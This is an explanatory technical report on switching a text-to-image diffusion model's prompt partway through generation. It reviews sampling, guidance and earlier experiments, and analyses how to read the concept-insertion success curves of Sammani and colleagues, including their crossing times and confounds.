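# Switching a diffusion model's text prompt partway through generation: the method, its confounds and how to read the success curves

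## How a diffusion model uses noise, steps and a text prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, work this way. The program uses the prompt at every step, so a researcher can swap it partway through, say from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person", and check whether the finished picture shows an old person. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) made the swap at many different steps and drew a success curve, which gives the share of finished pictures that show the new concept for each switching step. Interpreting the curve requires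 knowing what one step does and how the prompt affects it.

### Adding noise and removing it

The network learns from pictures that someone has deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took ordinary pictures and mixed in Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for every number in the picture. Write x_0 for the clean picture and ε for the noise. After t steps of spoiling, the mixture is

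x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") is a number that begins near 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. Each step s adds a small amount of noise, set by β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t. Ho and his co-authors used 1,000 steps, with β_s rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these settings, the formula gives about 0.28·x_0 + 0.96·ε at step 500 (calculated here, not reported in their paper). By step 1,000 the weight on the picture is about 0.006, so the result is effectively pure noise.

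In training, the program picks a picture, a step number and a sample of noise at random, mixes them by the formula, and gives the result to the network along with the step number. The network has to say what the noise was. Training then adjusts it to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture, because the mixing formula rearranges to

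x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

When x_t is nearly all noise, this guess can't be much better than an average over the many pictures that might be underneath. So the program removes only a little of the predicted noise, feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network, and repeats.

Ho and colleagues tracked the guess x̂_0 over a whole generation and found that large features of the picture appear first and details last. They also took half-finished pictures of faces and completed each one several times with different random noise. Faces completed from the same nearly clean picture differed only in fine detail, while those completed from the same very noisy picture shared only large-scale features. The experiment shows that a half-finished picture already contains some of the finished one, and contains more as the noise decreases. These models took no text, so the experiment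 doesn't show how prompts affect generation.

### Seeds and samplers

A random-number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same starting noise. Whether it also gives the same picture depends on the sampler, the rule for getting from one noisy picture to the next.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote down a family of such rules. In the notation used above, one step is

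x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

The first term is the current guess at the clean picture. The second puts back most of the predicted noise, so the result has the right noise level for the next step. The third adds fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t. One choice of σ_t gives the sampler of Ho et al., which is stochastic because it draws new noise at every step except the last. Setting σ_t to zero removes the third term and makes the sampler deterministic, so for a given model and settings, the starting noise and the prompts fully determine the picture.

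Both samplers can use the same trained network. The advantage of the deterministic one is that it can skip most of the thousand steps, and Song and colleagues reported that it made high-quality pictures 10 to 50 times faster. They also found that with this sampler, the same starting noise led to pictures with similar high-level features whether it took many steps or few.

The choice of sampler affects whether a difference between two images can be attributed to a midway prompt change. With a deterministic sampler, two runs with the same seed and first prompt are identical until one switches prompts, so any difference between the final images comes from the new prompt. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise during generation, which makes the runs diverge even with the same prompt unless the program reuses the same noise in both.

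In theory, averaging over many pictures partly removes the effect of the choice of sampler. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, explains that with a perfect network both kinds of sampler produce pictures distributed like the training data, though they differ in how a picture at one noise level relates to the same picture at another. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this equivalence does not automatically hold under guidance, the amplification of the prompt that text-to-image models routinely use. A success rate measured with one sampler is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the other.

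### Where the prompt comes in

Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture rather than on its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and the decoder expands the grid back into a picture. All the noising and denoising happens in the latent. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of the settings they tested, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The decoder runs only once, at the end, so a "half-finished picture" in such a model is strictly a half-finished latent.

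The text takes a separate route. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the denoising network, layers of cross-attention let each location in the latent draw on that list. Rombach and colleagues compute this as

softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where Q (the queries) comes from the latent, K and V (the keys and values) come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors. Each location's query gets a match score against every token's key. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of the tokens' values. A patch of latent where a face is forming can in this way take up a lot of "old" and very little of "photo".

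Later models process the text differently. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) kept the cross-attention of earlier Stable Diffusion versions but added a second text encoder. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding in a fixed representation of the text is not ideal. Their network puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence and lets them attend to each other, so the image also changes the representation of the text from layer to layer.

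In either design, the network takes the prompt as an input on each call, just as it takes the step number, so the prompt can change between calls. In the samplers described above, only the noisy latent passes from one step to the next. After a switch, the old prompt can therefore affect the picture only through its earlier effect on that latent.

### Guidance, and guidance in reverse

Attention by itself tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and so most systems amplify it. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition (in their case a class label such as "malamute") at random some of the time, so that one network learned to predict noise both with the condition and without it. During generation the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

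ε̂ = (1 + ω) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − ω · ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

Here c is the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and ω the guidance strength. The formula is equivalent to ε_θ(x_t, c) + ω · [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)], so the program starts from the prediction made with the prompt and adds ω times the difference the prompt makes.

As an example with invented values, suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent with the empty prompt and 0.30 with "a realistic photo of a person". With ω = 4, the guided prediction is 5 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.70, which is well above both predictions. Stronger guidance produces pictures that fit the condition better but look more alike, which Ho and Salimans describe as a trade-off between quality and diversity.

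Guidance scales often cause confusion. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) and *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) use a scale γ = 1 + ω. On that scale, 0 means no prompt, 1 means the prompt without amplification, and the example above has a strength of 5 rather than 4.

The formula has a consequence for prompt switching that Ho and Salimans do not discuss. Suppose that for the same half-finished latent the network predicts 0.34 with "a realistic photo of an old person". The guided prediction is then 5 × 0.34 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.90. The predictions for the two prompts were 0.04 apart before guidance and are 0.20 apart after it, because the term for the empty prompt cancels and the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 + ω. Guidance therefore amplifies the immediate effect of a new prompt at each step, so how late a concept can still get into the picture should depend on this setting as well as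 on the network. Sammani and colleagues left it at the value released with each Stable Diffusion model they tested. That is sensible for describing the models as people use them, but it means that a comparison between two models is also a comparison between two guidance settings.

Negative guidance reverses the sign of the guidance term to steer the picture away from a named concept. One version subtracts ω · [ε_θ(x_t, n) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)] from the guided prediction for the prompt, where n is the unwanted concept. If the network predicts 0.26 for "glasses" in the running example, the program subtracts 4 × 0.06 and the 0.70 becomes 0.46. Experimenters use negative guidance to make a concept less likely to appear before they prompt for it. It only pushes the prediction away from the concept at each step, and Sammani and colleagues found that it did not reliably keep the concept out when they used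 it alone.

### Straighter paths, and which way time runs

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are rectified-flow models, which mix picture and noise more simply. Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, trained networks to move between noise and data along paths as straight as possible. In the version that Esser and colleagues use, the mixture is

z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

with t running from 0 (the picture) to 1 (the noise), so that at t = 0.5 picture and noise have equal weight. The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed in which the latent should move, and the basic sampler simply follows it without adding fresh noise. A curved path takes many small steps to trace accurately, whereas a perfectly straight one would take a single step. Real models get only part of the way there, although Liu and Gong did obtain good pictures from one step. *ConceptAttention* (2025)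 describes FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 as the same combination of rectified flow with a network that processes text and image together, and *DiTailed* (2026) lists a run of recent image and video models built on rectified flow. Everything above about seeds, prompts as inputs and guidance carries over.

To compare models with different step counts, Sammani and colleagues divide the timestep by 1,000 to get a normalised time τ (tau). Generation runs from τ = 1, when the latent is pure noise, to τ = 0, when the picture is finished. In their experiments, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 took 50 steps, each covering 0.02 of τ, and SDXL took 40 steps of 0.025. A switch at τ = 0.6 therefore comes after 20 of the 50 steps in the first two models and after 16 of the 40 in SDXL. Since τ measures position in the schedule, the same value can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models.

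τ falls as generation proceeds, so "early" always means high τ and "late" means low τ. A concept that still gets into the picture at τ = 0.3 can therefore be added late. Authors number the steps in both directions. Ho, Jain and Abbeel count down from noise to picture, while Ho and Salimans count up.

The effect of changing the prompt should be fairly clear near the start and end of generation. When τ is close to 1, the latent contains almost nothing of any picture, and a new prompt has nearly the whole generation ahead of it. Esser and colleagues observe that the best prediction at pure noise is the mean of the data, which for a model with a prompt means the average of the pictures that fit the prompt. When τ is close to 0, the latent is nearly a finished picture, and the few remaining steps mostly settle fine detail. It is harder to predict which prompt the picture will follow if the change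 comes halfway, because the latent already contains a rough picture made under the first prompt, while every remaining step pushes it, with amplification, towards the second.

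## A dog that could not become a car: the first prompt-switching experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first researchers to switch a prompt partway through generation did it to justify a new model design. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) at NVIDIA wanted to replace the single denoising network with several, each specialised in a range of noise levels. This makes sense only if the network does different work at different stages, and they used two demonstrations to show that it does. One was the prompt switch, and the other was a set of attention maps showing that the network relied heavily on the text when the noise was high and much less when it was low.

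### Switching and keeping the new prompt

The NVIDIA demonstration is a row of five pictures. The program began with a prompt that mentioned a lemur and cards, then changed to one that mentioned a lion and honey for the last 0%, 7%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the steps. (In the caption, Balaji and colleagues define the percentages the other way round, as the share of steps under the first prompt, but the results they describe fit only this reading.)

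Switching the prompt with 7% of the steps left made no visible difference. Switching with 30% left produced a picture that showed the influence of both prompts, but the lion and the honey had replaced the lemur and the cards. When the switch came with 60% left, the second prompt overrode the first. If we treat the share of steps left as τ, a new animal could still appear at τ = 0.3, and the whole picture could still change at τ = 0.6.

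The caption doesn't identify the model, which matters because the paper describes a baseline with one shared network and ensembles of two or more networks. Each model's 64 by 64 picture also goes through two enlarging models that take the prompt as input, and it isn't clear whether their prompt was switched too.

Two years later, He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, published a similar row of pictures with a very different outcome. They were making sequences of pictures that change gradually from one prompt to another, and wanted to show how much the opening steps determine. Each picture took 25 steps. The program started with "A photo of dog, best quality, extremely detailed" and then replaced "dog" with "car", one step later in each successive picture. When the switch came after five steps, at τ = 0.8, the latent was still mostly noise,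 but the finished picture showed a dog, and the remaining twenty steps under "car" did little to change that.

So a lion could replace a lemur with 30% of the steps left, while a car could not replace a dog with 80% left. Several things could explain the gap:

- **The pair of concepts.** A half-formed lemur is a reasonable start for a lion, since both are furry animals with a head, a body and four legs. The outline of a dog is a poor start for a car.
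- **The seed.** Some starting noise may suit a car better than other starting noise, and each figure shows a single row.
- **The model and its settings.** eDiff-I reads the prompt through two text encoders, while He and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one, for their measured comparisons. Neither caption gives the guidance strength, and the same τ may correspond to different amounts of noise in the two models.
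- **What counts as changed.** Balaji and his co-authors noted which objects had been replaced and whether anything of the first prompt remained. He and his co-authors asked whether the main subject was still a dog.

We can't tell from the two figures which of these is responsible. Suppose a switch at τ = 0.8 turns the dog into a car for half of all seeds. A researcher who tries one seed is then equally likely to publish a dog that changes or one that doesn't. A longer row of pictures doesn't help much if they all start from the same noise, because the result may be particular to that noise. Both teams also used their row to support a design they were about to propose, which is a reasonable use of an illustration but weak evidence for a general cut-off. Finding the cause requires many seeds for each prompt pair and each model, which Sammani and colleagues later provided with their success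 curve.

He and his co-authors did run the switch on a larger scale, as a baseline for their own method. In each of five trials, they drew 100 random pairs of prompts and made a sequence of seven pictures per pair, with the switch at a different step in each picture. For prompts taken from the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the average visual distance between neighbouring pictures was 0.43, compared with 0.29 for one version of their method. A large distance could mean that a dog had become a car or that the dog had moved to the other side of the frame. They scored the sequences for smoothness, consistency and image quality, none of which measures how many pictures showed the second concept.

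### Giving the text a fixed window

When the new prompt stays in place until the end of generation, switching earlier also gives it more steps. In a 50-step generation, the new prompt gets 40 steps if the switch happens at τ = 0.8 and 10 if it happens at τ = 0.2. If the earlier switch works better, that may be because of its timing or because the new prompt had more steps.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion in Diffusion*, separated the effect of a prompt's timing from the effect of how long it is applied. They ran generations of 1,000 steps with no prompt except during one block of 100 steps, and moved that block to different points. They measured how well the finished picture matched the text with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors and scores their similarity by the angle between them. The text had the most effect when the block came near the start, and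 almost none once the picture's main content had settled. Since the block was always the same length, the difference must be due to timing.

The window experiment tests something narrower than the switch does. The program used the empty prompt outside the block, so an early prompt for a dog was never followed by one for a car. The result shows when text has the most effect on a picture that no other text is shaping, and it may overstate how well an early concept would persist against a competing prompt. CLIP similarity is also a matter of degree. A picture can score slightly higher because its colours suit the text, and no fixed score confirms that the named object is present.

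Adding an input early doesn't work best for every kind of input, either. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to build a picture around a given photograph of a face, so they repeatedly put the photograph's latent back into the generation. Ten volunteers rated the results 4.6 on a scale up to 5 when this happened from τ = 0.7 to 0.5, compared with 1.5 when it happened from 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.8 when it happened from 0.5 to 0.3. Wang and colleagues think that the surrounding noise at the earliest stage disturbs the face too much for it to survive.

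### Taking the text away

A third design starts with the prompt and then drops it. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that the evidence in *eDiff-I* came from a single case. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and replaced each caption with the empty prompt for the last part of the generation. Their practical aim was to speed up generation, since a step without text needs one prediction from the network instead of two. Dropping the caption for the last 30 of 50 steps saved about 27% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

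On that model, the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the caption, was 16.7 without the caption and 31.0 with it throughout. Using the caption for only the first 10 steps gave a score of 28.2, about 80% of the full improvement. The table below gives this percentage for all the combinations they tried, calculated for this report from their published scores. DDIM is the deterministic sampler of Song and colleagues, DPM-Solver is a faster sampler, and PixArt-α is a transformer-based text-to-image model.

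| Model | Sampler | Improvement kept with text for the first 20% of steps | Improvement kept with text for the first 40% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DDIM, 50 steps | 80% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 71% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DDIM, 50 steps | 88% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 89% | 98% |
| PixArt-α | DDIM, 50 steps | 3% | 37% |
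| PixArt-α | DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 36% | 92% |

The two Stable Diffusion models stop needing the caption surprisingly early in generation. PixArt-α needs it for longer, and how much longer depends heavily on the sampler. DDIM gave PixArt-α worse pictures even with the caption throughout, so part of that difference may come from a poor match between model and sampler. Still, the claim that the text matters only in the first few steps clearly doesn't hold for diffusion models in general.

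Yi and colleagues removed a caption that agreed with the picture already forming. Their numbers show that the model can finish a dog without the caption, but they don't establish when a picture stops responding to text, because switching the prompt to "car" at the same moment might still have changed the result. They argue that the text contributes less to each step because the picture has come to agree with it. If so, a prompt that disagrees with the picture could still contribute a good deal.

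They also ran the removal in reverse on Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting with the empty prompt and adding the text later. They compared each result with the picture that the same prompt produced when it was on throughout. Most of the resemblance disappeared as the number of initial steps without text rose from 0 to 20 out of 50. This comes closer to measuring how late a concept can enter, but the score depends on resemblance to the original picture, so a late prompt could produce a good blue bird in a different pose and still score badly.

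Another experiment by Yi and his co-authors is in effect a prompt switch. Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the vector for each token can reflect only that token and those before it. The end-of-text token comes last and can therefore reflect the whole prompt. Copies of it also fill the unused places in the token list, so they usually outnumber the words. Yi and his co-authors took 3,000 pairs of prompts and replaced each prompt's end-of-text token with its partner's. The pictures tended to follow the token rather than the words. Their average score from a model that answers questions about pictures was 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the token and 0.33 for the prompt that supplied the words.

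They then used the borrowed token only for the opening steps and restored the original one for the rest. As they shortened the swap, the picture's match with the borrowed token's prompt fell only slightly until the swap covered little more than the first few steps. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which five steps were enough to commit the picture to a dog. The test measures how much of the first prompt remains after a switch, whereas a success curve measures whether the second prompt takes effect. The same picture can show parts of both prompts. When the words "a brown chair" came with the token from "a blue bird", the picture showed a bird but kept some of the brown. Yi and his co-authors suggest that a colour can still be added because it doesn't conflict with the shape the token has already set, while a second object does.

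### Pictures that are half one thing

For some users, such a mixture is the goal. *Blending concepts with text-to-image diffusion models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of merging two prompts into one image, including a plain prompt switch. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model by 2026, with 25 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. Switching from "lion" to "cat" produced an animal with a lion's overall shape and a cat's finer details. Depending on their order, "peacock" and "eagle" could yield a peacock with an eagle's beak or an eagle with a peacock's plumage. Switching from "A portrait of a man" to an emotion such as "anger" typically kept the man but changed his features.

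The switch points they tried included 6 and 18 of the 25 steps. Switching earlier gave more weight to the second prompt. When the two prompts led to very different-looking pictures, switching too early could overwrite the first concept almost completely, and switching too late could fail to bring in enough of the second. This makes the dog-to-car result more puzzling, because dogs and cars look very different, yet the image stayed a dog when the prompt switched after only five of 25 steps. Dissimilarity may make it more likely that one concept dominates without determining which one.

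Late switches sometimes caused a different kind of damage, a loss of fine detail that can make a blend look like a drawing. Olearo and colleagues call this "cartoonification". The second prompt had clearly affected the picture then, even where it hadn't added its concept. An experimenter who checks only whether anything changed would count such a picture as a success.

Olearo and his co-authors also tried ten seeds for each pair, and found that the seed affected colours, poses and composition with every blending method. They then had 100 participants judge blends of 22 pairs of concepts. No method was best in every category, though participants often preferred the methods that change prompts during generation, including the switch, for making recognisable and well-integrated hybrids. We can't use the study to estimate how often a switch succeeds, because they held the seed fixed for each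 pair and picked the best outcomes for comparison, to show what each method could do under favourable conditions.

Their hybrids do make successes hard to count. With a yes-or-no question such as "does this picture show a cat?", the lion-shaped cat has to count as either a yes or a no. If half the answers at some switching time are yes, half the seeds may have produced a complete cat and the other half a complete lion. Or every seed may have produced something in between, with small differences deciding each answer.

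## Turning a person old: the procedure and the success curve

Sammani and colleagues made 100 rows of pictures instead of one, using a different seed for each, and counted how often the new concept appeared. They call the method Prompt-Conditioned Intervention. It requires only a way to change the prompt between steps, with no extra training or access to the network's inner layers. They applied it to five models and about 800 combinations of concept and setting.

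### From one seed to a curve

In their opening example, "a realistic photo of a person" is the base prompt, and "a realistic photo of an old person", which adds the concept, is the concept prompt. On a model that takes 50 steps, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a seed, generate the whole picture under the base prompt, and discard the seed if the picture already shows an old person.
2. Go back to the same starting noise and denoise it under the base prompt up to the switching step.
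3. Replace the base prompt with the concept prompt and run the remaining steps. The sampler and the guidance strength stay as they were.
4. Decode the latent and ask the judge whether the concept is there. The judge is Qwen-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, and its question for age groups begins "Is the person in the image a". A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.
5. Do this for every switching step and for 100 seeds, then average the answers at each switching time.

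The averages form the success curve, which Sammani and colleagues call Concept Insertion Success (CIS). A switch at τ = 1 comes before the first denoising step, so the concept prompt applies throughout and the success rate there is the ceiling. At τ = 0 no steps remain, so the result is the base picture. The success rate there is zero because step 1 of the procedure removed every seed whose base picture contained the concept.

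The procedure takes a lot of computing, and the paper lists running time as a limitation. With 50 switching times and 100 seeds, each pair of prompts requires 5,000 pictures and 5,000 questions to the judge. For 800 pairs, the total is 4 million pictures per model. These figures are calculated from the paper's settings.

If the program makes each picture from scratch, each seed takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 denoising steps. All the pictures from one seed share their opening steps under the base prompt, so the program can run the base prompt once, save the latent after every step, and start each continuation from the matching latent. The continuations take 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 steps and the base run takes 50, for a total of 1,325, a little over half as many. Some samplers reuse network predictions from earlier steps, and the program would have to save those too.

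Sammani and colleagues also suggest switching at fewer points, because averaging over many seeds lets a sparse curve approximate a dense one.

### Where the curve crosses 50% and 70%

Write C(τ) for the success rate after a switch at τ. To compare curves, Sammani and colleagues reduce each one to three numbers. The crossing time for a success level q is

τ_q = min{τ : C(τ) ≥ q}

and they use it for q = 0.50 and q = 0.70, which gives τ50 and τ70. The third number is the band width, W = τ70 − τ50. If a curve never reaches a level, they leave that crossing time undefined.

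A smaller τ means a later point in generation, so τ50 marks the latest switch that still works for half the seeds. τ70 is higher because the switch has to come earlier to work for 70% of them.

They chose 50% because it is the point where a concept becomes as likely as not to appear in the image. They describe 70% as a high-confidence level for reliable insertion that doesn't require near-certainty. A deterministic sampler gives the same result every time for a given seed and switch point, so the 50% chance comes from which seed a user happens to draw.

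Because the definition uses a "min", a chance bump in the curve can make a crossing time too early. Suppose C reaches 51% at τ = 0.40 by luck, drops to 47% at 0.42, and stays above 50% only from 0.46 on. τ50 is then 0.40, although most of the evidence points to 0.46. Sammani and colleagues report that the success rate never fell as τ rose in any subcategory or model. But their curves average over many pairs of prompts, and the curve for a single pair is less smooth.

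### Each seed has a last chance

The success curve is simple to interpret under two assumptions. The first is that the sampler is deterministic. Sammani and colleagues kept the sampler released with each Stable Diffusion model and don't name it, but the usual samplers for these models add no fresh noise. The second is that each seed has a last moment at which the switch works, and that any earlier switch works too.

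Call that moment L_i for seed i. A switch at τ succeeds for the seed exactly when τ is at least L_i, so

C(τ) = (number of seeds with L_i ≤ τ) / (number of seeds)

The success curve is the cumulative distribution of each seed's last chance for a successful switch: its height at any τ is the share of seeds whose last chance comes at that τ or later in generation. This follows directly from the procedure, although the derivation is not in the paper.

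In an invented example with ten seeds, nine produce an old person if the switch to the concept prompt comes early enough. The last moments at which the switch still works for these nine are 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The tenth seed never produces an old person, even with the concept prompt from the start.

| Switch at τ | Seeds that give an old person | Success rate |
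|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.65 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.70 to 1.00 | 9 | 90% |

Here τ50 = 0.50, τ70 = 0.60 and W = 0.10, and the ceiling is 0.9. The two crossing times are percentiles of the last moments, with the seed that never succeeds ranked above all the others.

The assumption of a single last moment could fail. Suppose a switch works for seed A at τ = 0.40, fails at 0.50 and works again from 0.60 upwards, while for seed B it works from 0.50 upwards. The combined success rate is 50% at 0.40, 50% at 0.50 and 100% at 0.60. It never falls, so the curve hides seed A's reversal. For both seeds, some switch at τ = 0.50 or later (lower τ) works, yet the curve shows 50% at that point instead of 100%. When seeds reverse in this way, the curve can only understate how late a concept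 can get in.

Reversals are likely when a picture is borderline, because a small change can change the judge's answer. The individual yes and no answers would show how often reversals happen. Sammani and colleagues must have collected those answers to draw their curves, but they report only the averages.

If reversals turned out to be rare, the experiment could use far fewer pictures. A program could try the middle switching time first, then search the later half if the switch worked or the earlier half if it didn't, and keep halving the range. With 50 possible last moments plus the possibility of none, six pictures per seed would be enough, or 600 for a curve instead of 5,000. This method assumes that each seed has a single last moment when switching still works, so a researcher would first need to check some seeds at every step.

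### The last chance and the first appearance

Sammani and colleagues introduce their work with the question "when does noise turn into a specific concept". The success curve measures only how late a new prompt can still introduce the concept. The paper's title in the conference listing, *Concept Insertion Success over Time in Diffusion Models through Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, describes this better.

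The two times can be far apart. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) examined a text-to-image model with sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into parts that people can name. Before the model had completed its first step, the location of those parts already predicted the composition of the finished picture surprisingly well. Yet the researchers could still control the composition by intervening in the early stages. A method that detects the first sign of a feature will therefore give an earlier time than one that finds the last point at which the feature can be changed.

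In newer models, too, the picture comes to match the prompt early. *CAST* (2026) scores how well the network's running guess at the clean picture matches the prompt at each step. The score rises steeply during the first 10–20% of generation and then levels off. The curve bends most sharply at about τ = 0.89 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.79 for FLUX.2-dev and 0.86 for Qwen-Image-2512 (converted from the paper's time scale, which runs the other way). Sammani and colleagues could still add accessories to half the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 by switching at about τ = 0.53, long after the overall match with the prompt had settled. The comparison is loose, because one study scored the match with a whole prompt and the other tested for a single added detail.

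Another approach directly measures when a single attribute appears. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a base prompt with a slightly changed version on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, to track how far the generation has resolved the difference between the two prompts. For "with blue walls" and "in black and white", the entropy falls quickly while the latent is still very noisy. This shows when the attribute becomes distinguishable, but not whether a user who first asked for blue walls later in the generation would still get them.

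Sammani and colleagues write that concepts with high crossing times "emerge earliest", but their measurements support a different claim, that the prompt has to name these concepts early. Suppose τ50 for "old" is 0.5. If "old" is in the prompt from the start, grey hair might already be recognisable at τ = 0.8. A switch after 0.5 may fail because the young face has become too settled to change or because too few steps remain to draw an old one, and the crossing time is the same in both cases.

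### What makes a curve wide

If the curve is a cumulative distribution, W measures how much the last moments differ from seed to seed, not how gradually any one picture changes.

In one invented case, every seed has an abrupt last moment, with no picture that looks half old, but these moments are spread over a long stretch of τ. The curve therefore rises slowly and W is large. In a second invented case, all the seeds behave alike, and the person's apparent age rises steadily as the switch moves earlier, from 30 at τ = 0.3 to 70 at τ = 0.7. The judge answers yes when the person looks 60 or older, so every answer changes at τ = 0.6 and W is zero, even though the apparent age changes gradually for every seed.

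W can also lead a user to see a transition where none takes place. If half the seeds have their last moment at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, the curve jumps to 50% at 0.3, stays flat and jumps again at 0.7, so W is 0.4. No seed's outcome depends on where between 0.3 and 0.7 the switch comes, so that stretch is not a period when a typical picture is still settling.

Only a small group of seeds determines W. With 100 seeds, the two crossing times are the 50th and 70th of the seeds' last moments, sorted from earliest to latest. The first 49 could lie almost anywhere before the 50th, and the last 30 almost anywhere after the 70th, without changing W. Sammani and colleagues say that W tracks the curve's maximum slope, but this holds only if the steepest part lies between 50% and 70%. In the ten-seed example, the steepest part lies just below 50%. The success rate rises by 20 points between τ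 = 0.45 and 0.50, while the next 20 points take twice as long.

They also say that averaging over seeds removes "seed-level noise" and leaves one representative curve. But with a deterministic sampler, the curve's shape comes from the differences between seeds. Each seed gives a sudden jump from 0 to 1, so a smooth curve averaged from 100 such jumps represents none of them. Khilar asks of a different measurement, "Whose commitment do we mean?", and notes that a researcher can also ask how certain a single picture's outcome already is. Similarly, *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) points out that earlier work on the timing of features describes whole distributions of pictures and leaves questions about single generations open. A histogram of the last moments would add some of the missing detail without extra runs, and would show whether the seeds fall into two groups.

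With a stochastic sampler, the 50% point on a similar-looking curve can have a different meaning. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that starts two linked generations from the same latent, separates them at a chosen step and lets each continue with its own random noise. The experiment fits an S-shaped curve to the agreement between the finished pictures and takes the 50% point as a commitment time. That time reflects how far fresh noise can drive the two copies apart without a new prompt.

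Combining concepts widens a curve just as combining seeds does. Suppose all seeds for one concept have their last moment at 0.4 and all seeds for another at 0.8. Each curve is perfectly sharp (W = 0), but their average stays at 50% from 0.4 to 0.8, so its W is 0.4. When Sammani and colleagues compare models, they avoid this by finding the crossing times for each pair of prompts and then averaging the times. For editing pictures, however, they average the curves for all the age concepts, from "baby" to "old", and use the result to choose a switching step for any of them. A user who asks for a 50% chance could then get a step that always works for one age and never for another.

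### Does a failed switch leave the picture alone?

Sammani and colleagues describe low success as a sign that the picture is nearly identical to the one from the base prompt. In their section on editing, they write that switching at τ30, where the success rate is 30%, doesn't affect the base picture at all.

An unchanged picture always counts as a failure, because the seed filter removed every base picture that already contained the concept. But a picture can also change and still count as a failure. For example, if a switch turns a 25-year-old into a 45-year-old in a different coat, the judge's answer to "old" should still be no.

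Their own editing test gives some evidence on this. They made edits for 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each, switching at several points on the success curve. They then used CLIP to score how well each edited picture matched the concept prompt and how similar it was to its base picture, where 1 means identical. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the similarity that the successful pictures would need if every failed one were unchanged and the success rates were as labelled.

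| Switch at | Similarity to base picture | Match with concept prompt | Implied similarity for successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ30 | 0.9343 | 0.2125 | 0.78 |
| τ50 | 0.8885 | 0.2236 | 0.78 |
| τ60 | 0.8625 | 0.2289 | 0.77 |
| τ70 | 0.8353 | 0.2341 | 0.76 |
| τ90 | 0.7679 | 0.2449 | 0.74 |

At τ30 the average similarity is below 1, so the switch affects some pictures, as it must if three in ten succeed. The averages are consistent with the weaker claim that failed switches leave the picture nearly unchanged. The implied similarity barely varies from row to row, as we would expect if each switch either added the concept or did almost nothing. But the averages would also fit if every picture at τ30 had changed slightly, to a similarity of about 0.93, whether or not it gained the concept. Separate averages for the successes and the failures would show which explanation is right.

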